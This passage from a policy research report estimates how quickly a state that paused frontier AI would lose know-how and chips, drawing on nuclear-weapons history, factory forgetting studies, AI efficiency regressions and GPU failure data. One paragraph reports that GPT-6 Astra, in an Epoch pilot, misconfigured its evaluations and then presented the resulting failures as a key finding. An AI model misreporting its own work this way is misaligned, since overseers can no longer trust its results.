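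The strikes are a good test of a short pause, but the strikers returned to their old jobs, and managers kept the line running while they were out, so some people stayed in practice. A state that gave up frontier AI for several years would have neither advantage. The criticism of the L-1011 figures is more serious, because if parts shortages drove up the hours, 4% a month is too high even for a factory that lost many of its workers.

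David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, studied ambulance runs to injured patients in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005. The records linked each run to individual paramedics, which offers a way to separate what people forget from what a company loses when they leave. The ship and aircraft data covered only whole yards or plants.

Their model gives the people who stay and the people who leave different decay rates. From one period to the next, a company keeps a share λ of the experience of a paramedic who stays and a smaller share γ of the experience of one who has left. A newcomer's recent runs may also count for less than a veteran's. If they count equally, the part of total forgetting due to turnover is

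(λ − γ) / (1 − γ)

and the rest is individual skill decay. To take invented numbers, if λ is 0.98 and γ is 0.94, turnover accounts for 0.04 / 0.06, or two-thirds. That happens to match the ratio that David and Brachet found, with turnover costing the companies twice as much as fading skill.

Ambulance companies may be unusually exposed to turnover, because dispatchers have to send the nearest free crew and cannot assign the hardest cases to the best people or arrange the work to make up for inexperience. Still, the ratio allows a rough check on the factory rates. In the earlier example of a state that stops alone, departures gave a decay rate of 0.26 a year. Adding half as much again for fading skill gives 0.39, which is a loss of 3.2% a month and a half-life of 1.8 years. This agrees with the lower factory rates partly by luck, because every step rests on an analogy. But it suggests that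 a few per cent a month is a reasonable guess for a team that is breaking up, and far too high for one that stays together.

### What bomb designers could not write down

The best-known argument that a whole technology can be lost is about nuclear weapons. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi published it in 1995, and MacKenzie sets it out at length in *Knowing Machines*. They argue that explicit knowledge is hard to destroy once enough copies exist, but tacit knowledge can die out if nobody practises it or passes it on. If building a bomb takes enough tacit knowledge, the world could partly "uninvent" the bomb by going long enough without designing or making any.

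Their first piece of evidence is the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, which grew far beyond its planned size even though it began with most of the relevant physics. In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber gave new recruits five lectures that contained the basic idea of the bomb. A year earlier J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the laboratory, had thought that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan called for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

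Part of that growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but much came from practical problems that the physicists had expected to be simple. The implosion bomb, for instance, uses a shell of high explosive to squeeze a plutonium core evenly from all sides. Nobody had ever needed to cast explosive so precisely, so the staff had to learn to do it without cracks or bubbles. In 18 months they received more than 20,000 castings for test implosions and rejected many others. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded in The Independent that technological skill had mattered as much as nuclear physics.

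MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories, who told them that half a century of computing had not replaced this sort of skill. By the 1980s designers worked with simulation programs of 100,000 to a million lines, but every program contained approximations, and some left out major pieces of physics. Designers adjusted the programs to fit the results of test explosions. Even then, they thought a prediction "pretty good" if the actual yield came within 25% of it.

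Designers filled the remaining gap with what they called judgement, a feel for when to trust the program and how a weapon would respond to age, temperature or a small manufacturing flaw. One designer tried to write this knowledge down in a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic". A physicist with the right background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One interviewee counted 80 good designers in the United States at the peak, around 1976, and about 50 in the late 1980s, while another put the later figure nearer 70.

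Factories had the same difficulty. When a part arrived with a nick or scratch, somebody had to decide whether it mattered. In the late 1980s, designers at the Livermore laboratory in California handled 150–200 such questions a month for each weapon system. To judge whether a metal surface for one warhead was clean enough to bond, inspectors watched for it to change from shiny to slightly hazy. Engineers had tried several instruments, but none matched the human eye.

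Many of these interviewees had a reason to stress judgement, because they opposed a ban on nuclear tests and needed to explain why tests were necessary. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computing specialists, who had the most to gain from denying it. A harder objection to answer is that most of the designers had spent their careers on compact, highly tuned warheads, where small errors can ruin the result, and a cruder bomb may need much less judgement.

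### Why later bomb programmes resembled reinvention

The dates that MacKenzie and Spinardi collected do not show that each country after the first found the bomb easier to build, although each should have if documents were enough.

| Country | Work began | First test or weapon | Years | Design help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Detailed diagram and description from a spy |
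| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Former Los Alamos staff and a manual written from memory |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Shredded but legible Soviet notes on implosion |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Uncertain |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | Uncertain |

The Soviet case comes closest to an experiment. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet team decided to copy it. Yuli Khariton, who led the work, asked for 70 people. His superiors wondered why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. Khariton later said his scientists and engineers had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments.

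Besides documents, Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos as part of its wartime mission, in many different divisions, and who afterwards helped to write down what they remembered. They could list the parts of the bomb and explain how it worked, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium without contaminating it. The explosive lenses shrank unevenly in their moulds, and the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape. By 1952 more than a thousand staff were working on the weapon, not counting industrial workers, and its design was no longer a copy of the American one.

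Pakistan reportedly received a complete and tested Chinese nuclear weapon design, yet took several years to master the implosion system. In the 1980s, Iraq tried to make up for its lack of know-how by buying foreign furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and software, but it still had no workable design by 1991. Observers blamed a shortage of skilled people, although an Israeli air raid had also destroyed Iraq's intended source of plutonium.

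MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude from these cases that a break of perhaps two generations could leave a country unable to follow its old drawings. It could still build a bomb, but it would have to rediscover much of what its predecessors had known, which would give inspectors time to notice. They compare tacit knowledge to friction because the need for it slows work without making it impossible.

The argument has several weak points, most of them acknowledged in the paper. Every programme in the table had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, so nobody can say how long the design work alone would have taken. Every country that tested a bomb seems to have succeeded the first time, which is surprising if the skill is so hard to acquire. (Livermore's first two bombs did fail, in 1953, despite its full access to Los Alamos documents, but it had deliberately tried something new.) Hydrogen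 bombs also spread faster than the argument would suggest. Of the four countries that followed the United States from the atomic to the hydrogen bomb, three took less time than the Americans had.

A country starting again would also know that a nuclear weapon can be built and which approaches had worked. It could borrow related skills from nuclear power, mining or conventional weapons, and it might settle for a crude design. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued that a small group with enough plutonium could make a bomb with kitchen bowls and plastic explosive, but he later co-wrote a study that gave much more weight to the skills such a group would lack.

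Nearly all this evidence concerns newcomers, which is the main difficulty in applying it to a state that has given up frontier AI. The Soviet and Pakistani teams had never built a bomb, whereas a returning state would have done the work before. An engineer who was 35 when the work stopped would still be of working age 25 years later. The uninvention argument therefore applies to the very long run. It gives little reason to expect a state to lose its know-how within five years if its experienced people are still in the country and willing to return to the work.

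### American weapons laboratories after 1992

The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in September 1992. Its weapons laboratories kept their staff, budgets and a large stock of weapons, but they lost the tests through which designers had learned their trade and checked each other's judgement. Anyone who had joined after 1982 had less than the ten years of practice that some designers considered necessary.

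The laboratories responded with a programme called stockpile stewardship. They bought the fastest computers available and used old test results to check new simulation programs. They built large lasers and X-ray machines to study parts of a weapon's detonation, and carried out underground experiments with plutonium that stopped short of a chain reaction. They also recorded interviews with retiring designers and paired younger designers with veterans.

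This approach preserves more know-how than an archive would, because people keep practising on something close to the real task. But the old tests covered particular designs, and a simulation that reproduces their results may still be wrong about a new one. One designer had told MacKenzie and Spinardi that several different models could fit the same test data, with no way of knowing when each would fail. After 1992, designers could no longer check a model with a new nuclear test.

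The clearest loss was in the manufacture of a material code-named Fogbank. Its purpose is secret, though outside experts believe it sits between the two stages of certain hydrogen bombs. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it until 1989, then shut down the production line. About a decade later, the government decided to refurbish the W76, a submarine-launched warhead that contains Fogbank, and needed a new supply.

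By then nearly everyone who knew the process had retired or moved on, and the plant had kept few records. Engineers built a new facility and reconstructed the method from what they could find, but the product did not behave like the original. They eventually discovered that the material depended on an impurity in one of the old ingredients. The modern process began by cleaning that ingredient more thoroughly, which removed the impurity. The original workers had apparently never known that the impurity mattered.

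The plant produced usable Fogbank again in 2008. Congressional auditors estimated that the problem cost about $69 million to solve and delayed the warhead by a year or more. Better records and a few more veterans would have helped, but they could not have supplied knowledge that nobody had. Only continuous production from the same supplies had kept the process working. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote a source who had warned years earlier that replacement materials are never exactly equivalent to the old ones.

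The United States did recover the ability to make Fogbank, though it took most of a decade. A rich laboratory with some surviving staff solved a problem that its predecessors had not known about. The case is good evidence that a single forgotten step can hold up an entire project, but Fogbank was one material out of thousands of parts, so we can infer little from it about how much the country had forgotten overall.

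### What South Africa kept

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It completed six bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It admitted to the programme only in 1993, after destroying the design documents.

South Africa kept its enriched uranium, which went under international safeguards, and a civilian nuclear industry with trained engineers. The people who had built the bombs still remembered their work after the papers were shredded. The bombs were also the simplest kind, which fires one piece of uranium into another, and MacKenzie and Spinardi single out South Africa as a possible exception to the rule that bomb programmes are large and ambitious. The country had less tacit knowledge to lose than the American laboratories did.

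How long a return would have taken is a matter of inference. The first programme needed about eight years, and much of that went on learning to enrich uranium. With the uranium already in hand and the designers still available, a second attempt in the early 1990s could probably have been far quicker. By now most of those designers will have reached retirement age, so the know-how has become the scarcer input, while the uranium has hardly changed. (*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament (2023)* uses the sociology of technology to ask what would make such a decision hard to undo.)

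### Why AI know-how may last longer

Frontier AI researchers can practise their work faster than people who build aircraft or test bombs. An L-1011 took 7–15 months to build, and workers could spend up to four weeks on a single assembly, so they repeated some tasks only rarely. An AI researcher can train a small model in hours or days, see what went wrong and try again. A training run can also leave a complete record, while a bomb test destroyed many of the instruments that measured it. AI researchers who are out of practice should therefore relearn their skills much faster than aircraft workers would.

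Much of the work in AI development is already code, which doesn't degrade and can be copied exactly. Benkard notes that researchers had documented forgetting in only three industries: aircraft, ships and service franchises. All three are labour-intensive and have high turnover. In industries such as semiconductors, engineers learn mainly by adjusting the process, and those adjustments can remain after the engineers leave. AI training looks more like these industries. If so, an estimate that know-how decays by 3–6% a month is probably too high for a developer that keeps its code and a core of its staff.

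But bomb designers were still needed even when their programs ran to a million lines, because somebody had to judge when to believe the output. AI may also have a counterpart to Fogbank, since old training code relies on particular chips and other people's software, and may depend on undocumented quirks of either. Some of the practice also comes from the largest training runs, which are rare and expensive, much as bomb tests were, and which a state would have to give up first.

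## Know-how for training large AI models

A team training a frontier model makes many of its most important decisions before the main run begins, including the model's size, the training methods and the data mixture (the proportions of web text, code, books and synthetic data). Testing every option at full scale would cost too much, so researchers try the options on small models and predict which results will hold in a model a thousand times larger. Some promising methods fail at scale, and a researcher who has watched several of them fail knows things that a list of the successful methods would leave out.

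Engineers also need skills for handling problems during the run. If the model suddenly stops improving, they have to work out whether the cause is bad data, a bug, a faulty chip or a setting that was safe on a smaller model. When this happened during the training of OPT-175B, which Meta released in 2022, the engineers went back to an earlier saved copy and continued with smaller adjustments to the weights. Meta reported that hardware failures also forced at least 35 manual restarts in about two months. Keeping a large cluster working is another skill, though research papers seldom describe it.

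### Where the know-how sits

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, describes this kind of knowledge in order to protect it from theft. It defines algorithmic insights as "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how" that materially improve AI systems. These include methods for training a model, improving it afterwards and running it efficiently. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets, chips and general knowledge that is already public. Routine competence, such as knowing how to restart a cluster, fits the definition less well because it need not be novel, but a state returning to frontier AI would need it just as much.

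Insights are found in code, documents, conversations and people's memories, often in several at once. For example, a training recipe may exist in a program, an internal write-up and the memories of the people who developed it. A state can copy the program and the write-up, but it can keep the conversations about it only if somebody archived the messages.

Insights that are hard to protect are also hard to lose, for the same reasons. Some take only a few sentences to explain, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that they could leak through an overheard phone call. Anyone who remembers such an insight can bring it back after ten years. A complete training pipeline, by contrast, may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which no one could memorise. It survives only if the state keeps the files and can find someone who can still make them work.

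Secrecy could speed up the loss of know-how. RAND's main recommendation is to divide sensitive knowledge into compartments, so that it is held in fewer places and fewer people know all of it. If a laboratory did this strictly and then closed, a handful of departures might leave nobody who understood how the parts fitted together. According to the report, a stolen recipe is also of little use to a thief who lacks the chips, data and engineers to use it. A state returning to its own archive would have the same problem.

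### Forgetting and going out of date

A laboratory can lose know-how in absolute terms, by forgetting a method, or relative to other developers, when its method goes out of date. Good records and a core of experienced staff protect only against forgetting. To keep its methods current, the state has to follow what developers elsewhere are doing.

The two losses partly overlap. If a better way of filtering data has become public by the time the state returns, it doesn't matter that the state has forgotten its old one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use "shelf life" to mean the period for which an insight keeps its special value. It ends when a better method replaces the insight or someone else discovers it independently. They say some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others for years.

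In the better studies, factories seem to lose at most a few per cent of their know-how a month, but no comparable estimate exists for an AI laboratory. There is better evidence on how fast AI methods improve, and therefore on how fast an unchanged method becomes outdated.

### How much private know-how is worth

The most direct evidence comes from three researchers at MIT. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared the computation that went into training each model with its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. Then they fitted this regression:

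ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β·log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score, adjusted so that random guessing earns zero, and the left-hand side is the log-odds of that score. C is the computation used to train the model. The term δ depends only on when the model came out, so it captures progress that developers share. The term ν depends on who made the model and captures a developer's lasting advantage, the "secret sauce" of the title. The term ε captures whatever is particular to the individual model.

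The estimate of β is 0.79, so a model scoring 50% would be expected to score about 69% with ten times as much computation.

Any other effect on the score can be converted into an equivalent amount of computation, M:

M = 10^(effect / β)

For models released between July 2024 and March 2025, δ is 0.692 higher than for those released before October 2023. That gives M = 10^(0.692 / 0.789), or about 7.5, which means that reaching a given score took about 7.5 times as much computation in early 2023 as in late 2024.

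At the frontier, computation mattered far more than know-how. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance differences there to computation. Their main comparison is between the best model in the earliest period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30%, and the best in the latest, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85% and used nearly 5,000 times as much training computation. That increase alone would have been enough to produce the whole improvement. GPT-4.5 used its computation less efficiently than the regression predicts for an OpenAI model of its date.

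Know-how mattered more for small models that reached a modest score. Google's Flan UL2 scored 17%, and Nvidia's later Minitron 4B scored 18% with about a fiftieth of the computation. Shared progress and company-specific advantages contributed about equally to that reduction.

Individual companies' advantages vary widely. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its computation and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Converting the paper's other coefficients in the same way gives roughly 5 times for Meta, 6 for Google, 9 for Anthropic and 10 for OpenAI. But the estimates for Anthropic and OpenAI are so imprecise that their true advantage could be zero. The study therefore provides little evidence about these two companies' know-how, which would be among the most important to a state giving up frontier AI.

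This advantage also includes high-quality datasets and "teacher" models, whose output helps to train other models. These are not know-how in the ordinary sense, and a state could keep them as files even if every researcher left.

Models from the same company also differed widely in efficiency. After allowing for computation and release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its computation as one at the 10th. Some of the gap must come from specialisation, since a model tuned for another purpose may do badly on an academic test, and some may come from experiments that worked better than others. Either way, a developer that has kept all its staff and files can fall far short of its own best efficiency, and a state that returned at a fifth of its former efficiency would still be within the range found at a single company.

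### How soon public progress replaces a lost advantage

Suppose a state's developers have private methods that let them reach a given score with a fifth of the computation other developers need. The state gives up frontier AI and forgets all of these methods, but it can use whatever is public when it returns. If public methods improve at the pace of the 7.5-fold shared gain, and that gain took about 1.75 years (early 2023 to late 2024), the time until they are five times as efficient is

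t = 1.75 × ln 5 / ln 7.5 ≈ 1.4 years

After about 1.4 years, the state could reach its old performance with its old amount of computation, even if it had forgotten all its private methods. Returning earlier would require more computation. On the same chips, a training run that used to take three months would take 15 months if the state resumed immediately, and nearly seven months if it resumed halfway through that period.

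The calculation applies only to a fixed target. A rival that kept its own fivefold advantage and adopted the new public methods would still be five times as efficient as the returning state.

At the same pace, a method that the state preserved perfectly would fall to half the efficiency of current methods in about seven months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a figure of eight months from an earlier study, which covered 2012 to 2023.

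However, it is an assumption that the 7.5-fold gain came at a steady rate. The regression coefficients put the shared gain at 7.8-fold by the middle period, October 2023 to June 2024, with no further improvement after that. The size of the gain also depends heavily on which models are included. The figures for major developers below come from applying the paper's conversion to its published coefficients.

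| Models compared | Shared gain | Time to replace a fivefold advantage |
|---|---|---|
| All 809 models | 7.5-fold | 1.4 years |
| 785 models on a mathematics test | 11-fold | 1.2 years |
| 122 models from ten major developers | 2.2-fold | 3.5 years |
| The smaller half of those 122 | 1.7-fold | 5.2 years |
| The larger half of those 122 | 51-fold | 0.7 years |

The gain is not statistically distinguishable from zero for the major developers as a whole or for their smaller models. The larger models are the most relevant to frontier AI, but there are only 61 of them. Extra computation also seems to have raised their scores less, which inflates the result because the formula divides by β. Public progress would probably replace a fivefold advantage within a few years, with 1.4 years as a central guess.

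"Shared" progress also isn't necessarily public. If several companies discovered the same method and all kept it secret, the regression would count it as shared, but a state outside the field could not copy it.

The data have other limits:

- They end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, developers have put much more effort into such models, and the know-how for training them may spread at a different speed.
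- Most of the results depend on one test. The mathematics test gives broadly similar results, although there the gap between models from the same company is 186-fold.
- The computation figures for leading private models are outside estimates, since the companies do not publish them.
- Many of the 809 models are modified versions of others, so the sample contains far fewer independent training runs than its size suggests.

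Another problem is that C covers only the run that produced the model. Denain and Wu found that most research computing goes to experiments and other work outside the final runs. A team that had forgotten which ideas fail would have to repeat some of those experiments, and the regression doesn't count the computing they would use.

### How long inside information stays valuable

Another way to estimate how long private knowledge stays valuable is to ask how far insiders are ahead of well-informed outsiders. In *How useful is the information you get*, a 2026 post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders compare how useful it would be for Buck to take a job at a frontier AI company or to have a crystal ball that showed everything an outsider would know some months from now. Buck's median guess is that the two would be equally useful if the crystal ball saw 2.5 months ahead.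 Staff at AI companies gave a similar median answer when Buck asked them.

The guess is about information that helps make AI safe, which is different from the skill of training a model. Buck and Anders rate algorithms and model designs as the least important kind of inside knowledge for their purpose, but these might matter most to a state that wanted to train a frontier model. Buck also has friends at the companies and hears plenty of rumours. Officials in a state that had left the field would probably hear less and be further behind.

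Some secrets have lasted much longer than 2.5 months. OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten months. In other cases several companies made the same discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to balance a model's size against its training data, before DeepMind published them. Buck and Anders expect the insiders' lead to shrink while companies compete to release models quickly, but to grow if one company pulls far ahead and no longer needs to hurry.

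Google DeepMind's employment contracts suggest that know-how stays useful for longer. Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind was holding some departing staff in Britain to clauses that barred them from joining a competitor for six to twelve months, while it kept paying them. A company would be unlikely to pay researchers for that long if everything useful they knew were out of date in ten weeks.

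But the length of the leave doesn't measure how fast know-how decays, because the clauses also serve other purposes. They discourage people from resigning and keep talented people away from competitors for a while, which would help an employer even if those people knew no secrets. They also protect product plans as well as training methods. The length depends on the law too. English courts enforce such clauses only for as long as an employer can justify, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally doesn't enforce them at all.

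A rival that waits a year to hire a DeepMind researcher presumably wants the person's skill more than their year-old secrets. If so, a state that has been out of the field for a year or two should worry more about whether it still has people who can judge new methods than about the methods it has forgotten.

### Can AI models carry the know-how?

AI models may now have that judgement too. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether they can choose and interpret experiments as well as human experts. Its eight AI research tasks covered subjects such as selecting training data and training small language models. The model being tested proposed the experiments and drew conclusions from the results. The same separate model always wrote and ran the code, so that the test would measure research judgement and not programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100 chip.

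Jaffe and Sherburn gave 24 human experts the same chip and the same coding model, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. The best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computation as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much computation they used, has doubled only about every 15 months.

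In November 2026 the evaluation group METR reported on how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. METR thought that AI doing research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. However, Anthropic's models work alongside its researchers and use its code and chips, and a returning state might have kept only some of these.

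The TasteVal tasks are also easier in some ways than frontier research. Each has a clear score that takes only minutes to compute, whereas researchers usually have to devise their own measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of two earlier Claude models fell by about half, although with so few tasks this could be chance. The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs and then ignored any smaller improvement, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

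More importantly for a returning state, every task fitted on one chip, so TasteVal doesn't show whether a model can predict which small-scale results will hold in a run on a hundred thousand chips. It also didn't test anyone's ability to rescue a failing run of that size or keep the cluster working.

None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented method. The human experts did not invent one either, and 72% of their submissions combined published methods. That kind of work might be enough for a state to regain its old level, but catching up with the frontier would probably require new ideas, which models seem worse at producing. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compared models' own ideas with a training method that human researchers had recently devised and the models had never seen. The models' best ideas achieved at most 15% of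 that method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own work, which includes planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. Hong (2026) reported in November that none of six recent models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and overlook the most important findings.

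In a pilot experiment from the previous round of tests, GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A similar mistake in a frontier training project could send a team in the wrong direction for weeks.

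Epoch AI studies the AI industry and does not train frontier models, so its tests are indirect evidence about training know-how. But they cover whole pieces of work, whereas TasteVal covers one part of research under tidy conditions. Together, the results suggest that current models could do much of the routine experimental work for a state returning to frontier AI and help its out-of-practice researchers catch up. The state would still need some experienced people to choose the problems and notice when an experiment has gone wrong, though it may need fewer such people each year if the models keep improving at anything like their recent pace.

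All this helps only if the state can still run such models or rent access to them. To run one, it needs the weights and enough working chips, and its agreement has to let it keep both. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are some months behind the best. If the state rents a model from abroad, it could lose access, and the model may also refuse the work. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused one of the eight TasteVal tasks.

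If the state keeps a capable model, part of its know-how will last as long as the model is stored, even if its researchers emigrate or retire. The model's knowledge stops at the date of its training, but it can be given newer papers. Before giving up frontier AI, a state could train a model on its laboratories' code, experiment logs and internal messages, but how much tacit knowledge this would save is unknown. Researchers who leave their experiments to a model may also get less practice themselves. If the state later lost access to the model, its researchers might have forgotten more than it expected.

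## Chips: failure, obsolescence and lost access

Training a new AI model takes far more chips than running a stored one. Chips fall behind newer ones much faster than they fail, and a state that depends on a foreign supplier can suddenly lose access to them.

### Where the figure of 9% a year comes from

A much-quoted estimate is that 9% of AI chips fail each year. It comes from Llama 3 405B, a model that Meta trained on 16,384 Nvidia H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists every interruption to the work over 54 days. There were 466, of which 47 were planned, mostly for maintenance. Among the 419 unexpected ones, 148 came from faulty chips and 72 from the high-bandwidth memory attached to them. Scaled up to a year, that is

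(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 0.09

or about nine faults a year for every hundred chips. Four smaller categories of chip fault would raise the result to 11%. (The paper also prints a percentage beside the 148 that would fit only 126 faults, which would lower the result to 8%, but the causes add up to 419 only if the count is 148.)

If every fault destroyed a chip, 91% of the chips would be left after one year, 62% after five and 39% after ten. A state that put aside 100,000 H100s would still have about 39,000 after a decade, more than twice as many as Meta used for Llama 3 405B.

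Meta's later figures are lower. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring job on about 32,000 chips, with 2.3 interruptions a day for every thousand servers. Of 678 interruptions, 155 came from memory and 50 from faulty chips. Assuming the usual eight chips per server, the same calculation gives about 3% a year. Another 122 interruptions came from devices on the internal connection that links chips to the rest of the server. Some of these were chip faults too, and counting all 122 as chip faults would give 5%.

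Meta credits part of the improvement to fixing specific faults and part to quickly removing malfunctioning chips. The removals make the rate look better than it is for the whole fleet, because a removed chip can't interrupt the job again.

### An interruption is not always a dead chip

Automated systems handled nearly all the Llama 3 interruptions, and only three needed much manual work. One bad machine can also cause many interruptions. In the later Meta job, engineers traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers.

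*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers two and a half years of error logs from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 1,168 Nvidia chips. Many errors cleared when someone reset the chip or rebooted the server. In one case a control processor inside a chip stopped responding, and the server was out of use for 23 hours while other jobs finished and it restarted. The chips can also replace a failing row of memory with a spare. Delta's engineers replaced chips that kept reporting errors after the spare rows ran out. On average, each server was available 99.5% of the time.

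So 9% is probably too high for permanent losses in the Llama 3 run, but it could be too low for an old fleet, since 54 days is too short to show how chips age.

Ageing would be a particular problem for very large training runs, in which one fault usually stops every chip. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 chips would fail every 18 minutes and take up to 10 minutes to restart, leaving 44% of the time for useful work. If age doubled the failure rate, the job would fail every nine minutes, before it had finished restarting. Meta has published a method that raises useful time to 80% by dividing the chips into groups and restarting only the group with the fault. A returning state could copy this method, or train on fewer chips and accept a longer run.

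### Chips that ran for six years or more

The best long-term evidence comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 Nvidia chips. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 19,319 chips installed before 2016, of which 4,220 (22%) failed. Many failed at around three and a half years, so a constant failure rate would predict too many losses at the start and too few in the middle.

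*GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020) covers 4,220 failures over more than 100,000 chip-years of operation, which works out to about 4% a year. The rate for the older chips alone was probably somewhat higher, because the total includes newer chips that rarely failed.

Titan needed extensive repairs and replacement chips to last that long. Its operators reworked the chip assemblies twice for mechanical problems and the circuit boards once. More than 30,000 chips served in a machine with 18,688 slots, so Oak Ridge must have brought in more than 11,000 replacements. Some of the chips it removed would presumably have failed if left in.

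Heat made a large difference to chip survival. Cold air entered Titan's cabinets at the bottom, so the lowest chips ran coolest. According to Goedecke's blog post *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the study's survival curves show that over 95% of chips in the lowest third of each cabinet survived three years. After six years, survival was above 90% in the best positions and just over 60% in the worst. A constant loss of 9% a year would have left 75% after three years and 57% after six.

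Titan's successor, Summit, had 27,648 Nvidia chips, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Oak Ridge National Laboratory to retire Summit supercomputer in November 2024*. It ran for almost six years. Oak Ridge's computing facility, the OLCF, had planned to close it after five but kept it for another year because it was still the fourth-fastest supercomputer in the country and scientists wanted to use it, according to OLCF's *Summit's bonus year of scientific achievement* (2024). The extra year required a new storage system because the old one was failing. OLCF's *Retiring and shredding the Alpine storage system* (2024) describes how crews destroyed the old one. A state that maintained its chips but neglected the equipment around them could end up without a working cluster.

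Cloud companies also report that their chips last for many years. Goedecke cites Google's statement that some of its own AI chips were still in full use after eight years. He also cites the head of Amazon's cloud business, who said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia first shipped in 2020. Companies have an interest in saying so, but the claim that a busy chip lasts "three years at the most" has weaker support. Goedecke traced it to a social media post quoting an unnamed Google architect, apparently from a paid interview.

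| Evidence | Loss per year | Half-life | Left after one year | Left after five years | Left after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later Meta job | 3% | 23 years | 97% | 86% | 74% |
| Titan | 4% | 17 years | 96% | 82% | 66% |
| Llama 3 run | 9% | 7 years | 91% | 62% | 39% |

The ten-year column goes beyond anything in the data, since neither Titan nor Summit reached its seventh birthday.

### Chips in storage

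All these chips were in use, many of them around the clock. A state that gave up frontier AI might switch its chips off and store them, but no failure data for stored AI chips have come to light. The effect of heat on Titan's chips suggests that cool, idle chips would last longer than busy ones. But storage has its own risks, such as damp, corrosion and faults that appear only when the chips are switched back on. It is reasonable to assume that well-kept idle chips fail at less than 9% a year, but nobody has tested this.

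A state could reduce the uncertainty by starting up a sample of its stored servers every few months. It could also use the chips for other work, such as weather forecasting. That would wear them out faster, but the state would find faults while spare parts were still on sale, and the staff who run the cluster would stay in practice.

### How long a chip design stays at the frontier

A working chip can still be too slow for the largest training runs. Epoch AI measured how long each chip design stayed in use for such runs, from the chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Epoch counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training computation when it was published.

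Epoch left out any chip design that had been used to train a frontier model in the previous seven months, because it might still be used to train another. Of the past gaps between consecutive frontier models trained on the same design, 95% were shorter than seven months.

The five remaining designs from Nvidia's V100 onwards had a median lifespan of 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. Seven older designs had a median of 2.6 years. Epoch prefers the newer group because industrial-scale training began with the V100, though five designs are a small sample. Developers often publish a model weeks or months after training ends, so the true lifespans are a little shorter.

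Epoch measures from the date a design goes on sale, not the date a customer buys it. If a state gave up frontier AI when its newest chips were of a year-old design, the median implies that the leading developers would move on from that design about three years later. Chips bought late in a design's life would have less time before that happened.

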